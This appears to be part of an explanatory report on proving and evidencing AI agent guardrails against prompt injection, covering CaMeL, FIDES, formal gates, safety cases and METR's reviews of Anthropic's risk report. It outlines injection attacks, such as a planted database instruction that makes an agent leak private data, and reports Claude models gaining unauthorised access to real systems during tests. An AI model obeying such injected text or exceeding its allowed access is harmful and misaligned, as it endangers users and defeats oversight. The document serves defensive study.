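Peters-Gill and colleagues asked whether a team of agents is safe if CaMeL protects each of them. They built a team in which one agent read a database, another sent notifications and a third coordinated them. The coordinator correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted, but it included a summary of them in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent trusted the whole request because it came from the coordinator, which was its "user". An instruction planted in the database made the notification agent send private data to an outsider, even though each agent had followed its own plan.

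Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such team violates control-flow integrity if at least one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their remedy is to send instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with the separate channels. Protecting each agent separately did not guarantee the whole team's control-flow integrity, though someone who saw only the 0.2% might think it was good enough.

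### FIDES

Microsoft's system, FIDES, also hides untrusted text from the planning model, but it plans one step at a time. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give every piece of data two labels. One records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and the other records who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one message, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If either message is untrusted, the summary is untrusted too.

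The software can then enforce two policies. The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision is based on trusted data, and it may send information only to people allowed to read it.

Sometimes the planning model needs to know what a message says, for example whether it asks for a meeting. FIDES can have a second model answer this with only "yes" or "no". That answer is too short to carry an instruction, so a developer may decide to let the planning model act on it. A stranger could still use the answer to get an unwanted meeting into the calendar.

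Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the agent's data that differ only in their secret parts, and let g be the combined effect of the steps that the agent took. The property is that

if d₁ and d₂ have the same public part, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) do too

In other words, running the same steps on different secrets leaves the same public data, so the steps can't have copied a secret into a public place. But the agent's choice of steps can still reveal something about a secret. If the assistant looks up a company's website only after reading a confidential message about a merger, whoever runs the website might guess why. Costa and colleagues rejected a stronger property that would prevent this, because an agent that had read anything secret could then use almost no tools with publicly visible effects.

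The proof assumes that the labels are correct and that the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. It also treats the model as deterministic and does not cover leaks through timing or network packet size.

On AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off and none with them on. So hiding the text stopped most of the attacks, but the guarantee came from the policies. The table shows how many ordinary tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o:

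| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both have policy checks (the last two columns). FIDES's completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than that of the unprotected agent a developer might otherwise deploy. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with policy checks doubled to 16 points.

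Some of the loss is unavoidable. In about 44% of the banking tasks, the right actions depend on what the agent reads, such as when the user tells it to follow the instructions in a landlord's letter. FIDES blocks many of these tasks on purpose. Only 5% of the email, calendar and file tasks are like this, which supports Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' view that an email assistant can usually plan first. Most of the 16 points FIDES lost on those tasks must therefore have other causes, such as the model's mistakes in using the system, which better models should reduce.

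### A proof against the model itself

CaMeL and FIDES are designed for an honest model that an outsider may fool. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that the model is the attacker and knows all the rules. The model must submit each action in a fixed format. Ordinary software translates the action into logic, and a solver (a program that looks for contradictions) checks it against the rules and a record of what has happened so far.

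In their main example, an agent may transfer at most 500 a day. If o is the total transferred so far and ℓ is the limit, the rule is

o ≤ ℓ

If an agent tries to send 200 three times, the running total would go from 200 to 400 to 600, so the solver blocks the third transfer for exceeding the limit. A check that looked at each transfer separately would allow all three. Another rule stops the agent from raising the limit without the necessary privileges.

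The theorem is that if the system starts in a state that obeys the rules, it never reaches one that breaks them. The proof is by induction. At each step, the gate either blocks the action, which leaves the state unchanged, or allows it after checking that the resulting state obeys the rules. Wu and colleagues name Gödel and Turing as inspiration, but the proof doesn't depend on their results.

This holds however clever the model is, provided that every action goes through the gate, the model cannot change the rules or the record, and the logical description of an action matches what the action does. The last condition is the hardest to ensure, and Wu and colleagues call the translation from everyday language into logic an open problem. The solver also checks only whether an action is compatible with the rules. If the description didn't specify the amount of a transfer, the solver could approve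 the transfer because some amount would be within the limit. Their software avoids this in the example by extracting the exact amount first.

Wu and colleagues tested the gate on the transfer task and on one 12-round attempt to smuggle data out of a simulated company. They present both tests as illustrations. On the transfer task, the gate blocked every attack and no legitimate transfers in runs with five models. A sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid runs. The absence of blocked legitimate transfers is weak evidence that the gate preserves usefulness, because the researchers built the task around a few exactly defined actions. They acknowledge that their method suits a short list of fixed rights better than broad business rules.

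### Zero leaks in 15,000 attacks

A fixed rule can also check what a model writes. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) report that such a check had no leaks in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence they tested leaked at least once.

The task was very narrow. The researchers put three secrets, such as a login token, into a chatbot's standing instructions, and an adaptive program tried to extract them. Defences that relied on the model to protect the secrets failed after 49 to 277 rounds of ten attacks each. The successful defence was a few lines of ordinary code that blocked any answer containing a piece of text from the instructions.

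The number of attacks is weak evidence because the researchers detected leaks by matching text, just as the filter did. Their scoring program looked for the secrets, the chatbot's name or at least seven consecutive words from the instructions. An answer with any of these should already have triggered the filter, so the test's design kept the result close to zero. If the model had reworded or encoded a secret, both the filter and the scoring program could have missed it, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The total number of attacks is also unclear, since they describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.

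Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product. Still, the filter does guarantee that no answer contains an exact copy of a protected string, as long as the code works and every answer passes through it. The paper's better advice is to keep secrets out of the model's instructions, since a model can't reveal a password it never received.

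### What a formal proof consists of

The guarantees in CaMeL, FIDES and Wu's gate depend on ordinary software doing what its designers intended. One way to prove this is formal verification, which requires an exact specification, a proof that a machine can check and a list of assumptions.

The specification for the email assistant's address-book rule might read, "Whenever the software passes a message to the mail server, every recipient is in the address book at that moment." "Every recipient" includes anyone copied on the message, and "at that moment" covers a contact whom the user deletes between the check and the sending. An assistant that never sends mail would also meet this specification, so the developer must also require the software to send messages to permitted recipients.

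The proof shows that the program meets the specification for every possible input. A separate program called a proof checker verifies each step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. The assumptions might be that the compiler and the chip work correctly, that nothing else on the computer can contact the mail server, and that an attacker can't edit the address book.

Such proofs used to take a lot of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). Anthropic worked with a company called Theorem on the project, and Claude sometimes had to fix bugs it had found before it could complete a proof.

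Each proof covers much less than the number of libraries might suggest. One shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided they do only one thing at a time. It doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of mistake, such as emailing a tax return to a stranger.

For agents, the main benefit of making proofs easier to produce is that developers could verify an interpreter or a gate. These are small programs, and people can describe exactly what they should do. The language model could stay unverified, because the guarantee wouldn't depend on its output.

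### What gets past the guarantee

**Rules can be wrong or missing.** *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) tested a gate with fixed rules for coding agents on 132 attacks and 120 harmless actions. The gate blocked 124 of the attacks, then all 132 after the researchers added five rules, and it blocked no harmless actions in either test. But the perfect score shows only that the new rules cover the eight attacks that had got through, and new attacks might reveal more gaps. Wu and colleagues warn that if rule writers forget a rule, an agent can do harm while obeying all the others. According to *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), it is unclear whether existing guardrails of this kind cover what real deployments need.

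An attack can do harm without breaking the rules. In CaMeL's plan for the morning's messages, a stranger could plant a false claim in Maria's summary that the user has approved a fraudulent invoice. The assistant would still send the summary to the right person, in the right order, using only data she may read. The zero for FIDES also depends partly on what counts as harm. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with its policies on, and Costa and colleagues reclassified all three. Their reasons for reclassifying attacks include that the policy allowed the action, or that the attack only changed some text. This is fair in a test of whether the policies work, but a user who acted on the altered text might still be harmed.

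Many systems ask the user whether to allow an action that a policy has blocked. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful user can miss data hidden in an email. In Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, most testers let a dangerous command through. A strict policy can make this worse, because users who are asked unnecessary questions learn to click "yes".

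An observer may learn a secret through side channels, such as how long the assistant takes, how much data it sends or which tools it uses. The proof for FIDES does not cover these channels. They matter more for a company whose competitors can watch its network traffic than for a household's email.

**Bugs in the enforcing code.** CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that this brings in features that make programs hard to analyse, such as code that can inspect itself, and recommends a language designed for security. If the interpreter has a bug that loses a label, the policy check will use the wrong information. Formal verification could rule out this kind of mistake.

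CaMeL and FIDES trust the user's request, so they offer no protection against a malicious user, such as one who asks the assistant to write a fraudulent invoice. The planning model might refuse, but then the guardrail is the model's training, which a jailbreak could defeat. Rules about actions, like Wu's transfer limit, apply to malicious users too, but they can't stop someone from reading a dangerous answer.

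### Can anyone specify "harmful"?

All these guarantees replace "harmful" with something software can check, such as a recipient, a label or a total. Forbidding harm itself would be better, but nobody has defined it exactly for an agent that does many kinds of work.

The software may not have the information it needs. Suppose the assistant receives two invoices with the same wording, amount and type of sender, one for work a plumber did last week and the other for work that never happened. If the gate's inputs are the same in both cases, it has to treat them alike, so it will either pay the fake invoice or reject the real one. The gate would need information about whether the plumber did the work, which a better solver can't supply.

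Another difficulty is that users often want an agent to follow instructions from other people. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had left open. Some requests gave every detail, others left out an amount or a recipient, and a few told the agent to do everything on a to-do list on a web page. Without a defence, the standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43.3% of the time when the request gave every detail and 87.5% when it pointed the agent to a to-do list. A rule against obeying text from a web page would stop these attacks, but it would also forbid what the user asked for. The agent would need to know which items on the list the user would have approved, and the user may not have thought about that.

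Even an exact definition might not be enough. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper theorem shows that for some rules that are easy to state, no method can confirm every case of compliance.

Developers can still specify particular harms, and the useful specifications tend to limit damage without judging intentions. For example, a developer can limit losses from fraud without defining it, by allowing the assistant to pay only suppliers already in the accounts and no more than 500 a day in total. This rule would let through a fake invoice for 400 from a dishonest supplier in the accounts, but it would stop one for 40,000 from an unlisted supplier, however persuasive the accompanying email.

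## What would count as evidence for a claim of robustness?

A developer who claims that the email assistant never pays out more than 500 a day can support this with a proof about a small piece of software. A claim that nobody can trick the assistant needs different evidence, and a claim that its guardrails are "robust" is too vague for any evidence to settle. What a buyer should ask for depends on which kind of claim the developer is making:

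| Claim | What supports it | What refutes it | How people overstate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has found an attack that works | A record of who searched, how hard and with what results | One working attack | "It can't be broken" |
| Attacks succeed at a rate below p | A large random sample of a stated kind of attack, with reliable judging | A rate clearly above p in another such sample | Applying the rate to attackers who choose their own inputs |
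| Finding a working attack costs more than C | Skilled teams that each spent more than C and failed | A team that succeeded for less | Leaving out the date, or the low cost of copying an attack |
| No attack in the class K works | A proof or a complete test, with evidence for its assumptions | One successful attack from K | Dropping the definition of K |

A developer that says nobody has found an attack knows only that nobody has reported one to it. A thief with a working attack has good reason to keep it secret, so the developer should also explain how it would learn of unreported attacks.

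Testers can easily overstate cost claims by counting attempts instead of teams. Suppose 20 teams each spend $20,000 attacking the assistant, send it a million emails between them, and all fail. The emails aren't independent trials, since each team tries variations on a few ideas, so it is safer to count teams. By the method behind the rule of three, 20 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 14% per team. At that rate, there is a 78% chance that at least one of the next ten teams gets through. With only three teams, the upper bound would be 63%. Even these figures assume that the teams work independently and are as good as the real attackers.

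When a claim covers a whole class of attacks, most of the testing should target the proof's assumptions, such as who can edit the address book. These are much easier to check than how a language model will respond to every email.

### The terms of the search

Besides describing the attackers and their budget afterwards, the developer should fix some terms before the search begins.

A claim of robustness should specify the threat model before testing. If testers may send only plain text, their failure to break the guardrails isn't evidence about attacks through attached documents. The developer also shouldn't decide after a successful attack that it was out of scope.

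The stopping rule, which says when the search ends, also matters. If testers have an even chance of breaking the assistant in any given week, and the developer repeats the test until a week passes without a break, there is a 97% chance of getting such a week within the first five. "A week of expert attacks found nothing" would be true but almost worthless as evidence. Developers can avoid this problem by setting the length of the test in advance and reporting every round. If the developer repairs the guardrails after a break, the search has to start again, preferably with new testers.

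Testers also need independence and access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as requirements and says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Testers should have at least as much access as attackers could get, including details of the guardrails if these might leak.

Rewards should be large enough to attract people who could otherwise profit from an attack. An unclaimed reward of $50,000 suggests that nobody who knew about it expected to find a working attack for much less. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer that also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls below what an attacker might pay. Those prices are useful evidence because an attacker can buy a jailbreak instead of finding one.

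Finally, the developer should publish both successful and failed attacks, and state when the claim expires. It can withhold the text of attacks that still work while reporting how many there were, what resources they required and what they achieved.

### How a safety case connects the evidence

A developer can use a safety case to explain why all this evidence shows that the system is safe enough to release. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer starts with one broad claim, divides it into smaller ones, and attaches evidence to each.

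In *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, AISI proposed five steps for developers to justify their safeguards. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and who might attempt it, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to keep testing after release, and explains why all of this is sufficient. AISI researchers then helped Clymer and colleagues write a worked example, which AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents as a way to connect test results to decisions.

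In the example, an assistant would be dangerous without safeguards. Its developer wants to show that releasing it adds no more than an agreed amount of expected harm, T. The attackers are novices who act alone, have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt. Dangerous capability tests have shown that the assistant could help them cause large-scale harm in one particular way.

### From red-team hours to risk

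Experts write a set of requests that covers this route, and red-teamers then try to get the assistant to answer them. For each red-teamer, the developer plots a curve of requests answered against hours spent, counting a partly useful answer as a fraction of a request.

Banning accounts would interrupt the search, so Clymer and colleagues test bans separately. The software notifies red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account. If that takes three days and a red-teamer would have lost four accounts, the developer adds 12 days. The developer then combines the adjusted curves and extends them to larger numbers of requests.

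To turn effort into risk, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model. Suppose that an attacker can make Q useful requests per day to an assistant without safeguards, and that E(r) is the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. If p_pre(t) is the chance of causing the harm after working for time t without safeguards, and p_post(t) is the chance with them, then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

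This means that safeguards delay attackers but don't change what they can eventually achieve. The risk in each case is

R = a × D × average of p(T)

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, and the average is over T, here the time that different attackers are willing to spend (not the harm threshold). The uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all. The paper's printed formula for the second risk uses p_pre, evidently by mistake, since p_pre describes a world where the unguarded assistant is available.

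Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. An attacker needs answers to 100 requests and can make five a day, so the work takes 20 days without safeguards. The red team's results imply that evading the safeguards takes another 60. Anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success, and anyone who gives up earlier has none. There are 50 attempts a year. If 40% of attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 80, we get:

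| | Attackers who finish | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 2 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| No assistant (assumed) | – | 0.05 |

Releasing the guarded assistant therefore adds 0.2 successes a year, or one every five years. The developer multiplies this rate by D and compares the product with the threshold.

### The weakest link

The step from attackers' effort to risk is the weakest. The developer can measure how long red-teamers take, but nobody has good data on how many people will attempt a rare catastrophe or how long they will persist. In the example, if 15% of attackers rather than 5% would persist for 80 days, the added risk is 3.5 times as large with the same red-team results. The safety case supports the uplift model's assumptions and parameters only with "expert assessment". Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model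 with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally better than none. They also warn that always choosing the most cautious value can produce false alarms and burden developers for no benefit.

The estimate of attackers' effort can be too high, because attackers can share what they find. The safety case assumes that red-teamers are on average more competent than novices, but a novice can use a copied jailbreak without being competent. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that takes two days to apply instead of 60, the work in the example takes 22 days, and the expected number of successes rises from 0.25 to nearly 2.

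Clymer and colleagues deal with this by requiring the developer to keep testing after release and to respond within a month when the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold. In a simulation with example values, a universal jailbreak appeared suddenly and the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so responding within a month was soon enough. But the month starts when the developer identifies the problem, so the response would come too late if attackers kept the jailbreak secret for more than two months.

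This approach doesn't transfer easily to prompt injection. The simulated attackers needed weeks of help, but a stranger who gets one email past the assistant's guardrails can steal a file within seconds. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can do serious harm, and that they have no answer yet for rapid harm. A safety case for the email assistant would have to rely more on rules that limit the damage from the first successful attack.

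A safety case also needs evidence that the safeguards are running. In the example, this evidence consists of the developer's stated policies and a judgement that an outsider is unlikely to remove the safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a simpler failure. Anthropic first released models with its bioweapon classifiers in May 2025, but the classifiers didn't run on some of its contractors' traffic until April 2026. Red-teaming results for the classifiers would not have applied to those chats, however long the testing had lasted.

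### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic disclosed the missing filters in August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of 15 July. The report considers three kinds of catastrophic risk, according to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside explanation of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the part on misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer didn't intend. Misalignment is a different problem from jailbreaks, but the report is structured like a safety case, and some of its claims concern guardrails.

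Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour. It also argued that monitoring, sandboxes and other barriers would probably prevent catastrophic harm from less pervasive problems. It concluded that the risk was low, up from "very low" in February.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, accepted as METR's best guess that the risk was low. Unlike Anthropic, they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had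 left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

How long a safety conclusion holds depends partly on the reason for accepting it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes inability safety cases, which rest on the model being unable to do the harm, from control safety cases, which rest on safeguards preventing it. METR mostly accepted an inability argument, which a more capable model could invalidate even if the safeguards stayed the same. Similarly, an email assistant that can't make payments is safe from payment fraud only until its developer adds that ability.

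Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and METR didn't change any conclusions. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

With much more access, METR reached a similar verdict on another part of the report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers could check less for themselves this time, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in a companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*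 (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its access depends on Anthropic's permission, and its social ties to AI companies would disqualify a financial auditor. METR discloses such ties and shares a research centre with employees of AI companies. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but it does publish unwelcome findings. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report's February edition didn't adequately support its conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

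Readers would depend less on an evaluator's independence if they could see the evidence. Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, argues this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise to verify or disprove, so outsiders should spend less time checking safety cases and more time producing and publishing evidence. Claims about guardrails can be more precise, so a safety case is more useful for guardrails. Her argument for publication still applies, because published evidence lets other scientists judge the evaluator as well as the company.

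Preparing evidence for outsiders can also reveal mistakes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling files for METR discovered a missing batch of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

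### Making attacks cost too much

Some security experts, including Vassilev, think the realistic aim is to make attacks cost more than attackers can spend. In December 2025, OpenAI and David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubted that anyone would ever fully solve prompt injection, which OpenAI compared to scams and social engineering.

Judging security by the resources an attack requires has a good record in other fields. Banks, for example, claim only that opening a vault would take longer than the guards take to arrive. This approach also gives developers something to measure and improve.

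The cost of an attack has to exceed what the attacker can gain from all the victims together. Suppose finding a working prompt injection costs $20,000, and the attacker emails it to 10,000 people at almost no cost. If it works on 1% of them and steals $500 from each, the attacker collects $50,000, for a profit of $30,000. If the assistant's software limits payments to new recipients to $100, the same attack brings in $10,000 and loses money. Limiting the damage can therefore deter attackers without making an attack harder to find. But this calculation doesn't apply to a spy who wants one person's mail, or to somebody who attacks for fun.

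Critics can reply that AI is making attacks cheaper. Programs already do much of the search for attacks, as in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, and the models that write the attacks keep improving. If the cost of finding an attack halves every six months, one that costs $20,000 to find today will cost $1,250 in two years. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses first. Whether this keeps attacks expensive depends on whether defenders search harder than attackers and how quickly fixes reach users, so developers can't assume that it will.

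This is a serious objection to cost claims that have no date, but it doesn't defeat the approach. A developer can repeat the measurement with the newest attacking models and claim only that the cost will stay above C for the next few months. Cheaper attacks also make guarantees more valuable, because if the address-book rule holds for every email, it holds no matter how cheaply attackers can write them.

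### Why evidence gets old

Evidence can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. In October 2024 AISI pointed out that outside developments, such as new agent frameworks or new ways around safeguards, can let users do more with an existing model. A test of the email assistant in March doesn't cover a method published in April.

Updating the model also undermines old results, sometimes badly, as the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in Franco's study suggests.

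New tools add cases to check. Adding a seventh tool to the gate with 24 cases brings the total to 28, which a test program can check instantly. But if the new tool can run code, it may let mail bypass the gate even if all 28 checks pass.

An agent's environment can also differ from what the developer believes. In the four Claude incidents, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. METR's August 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents also described supposedly isolated agents reaching systems outside their test. Any safety claim that depended on isolation would have been wrong in both cases, however well the model had done in earlier tests.

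A claim should expire on a fixed date, or earlier if the model, tools, permissions or guardrails change. The date matters most for claims about the cost of an attack and claims based on failed searches for one, because new attack methods can overturn them. A proof about a gate remains valid as long as the code is unchanged and the assumptions hold, so the developer mainly needs to monitor those.

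### What New York and Illinois require

Two state laws that take effect on 1 January 2027 will require some evidence from the largest developers. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

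A framework describes what a developer intends to do, and an incident report comes after something has gone wrong. An audit could catch an unsupported claim earlier, if the auditors can see the underlying evidence.

### Rewriting the claim

Suppose that the email assistant's developer wants to advertise that "our agent's guardrails cannot be broken". This names no attacker, action, version or date. With invented results, a claim that evidence could support might read:

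> Version 4.2 of the assistant cannot send mail to an address outside its user's address book, no matter what is in the emails it reads. A machine-checked proof covers the software that sends mail. The proof assumes that mail can leave only through this software and that only the user can edit the address book. An outside company tested both assumptions in January 2027. The proof does not rule out emails that lead the assistant to misinform its user or send a file to the wrong contact. In February, 20 outside teams tried to cause these failures by email. Each had full details of the guardrails, a private copy of the assistant, 200 hours and the chance of a $50,000 reward. Three teams succeeded, the fastest in 35 hours. After repairs, 20 new teams tried in March on the same terms and all failed. Up to 14% of similar teams might still succeed (95% confidence). The guardrails blocked 0.8% of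 legitimate tasks in a test on ordinary mail. These claims expire on 30 September 2027, or as soon as the developer changes the model, tools, permissions or guardrails. Until then, the developer will publish every confirmed break within a week.

A single email that gets the assistant to write to an outside address would refute the first paragraph. If one new team got a file sent to the wrong contact, that wouldn't refute the 14% estimate, but the developer would have to publish the break, and customers could decide whether to keep using the assistant. A household might accept that risk, but a law firm might not, since sending a client's file to the wrong contact could do serious damage even if the address is in the address book.
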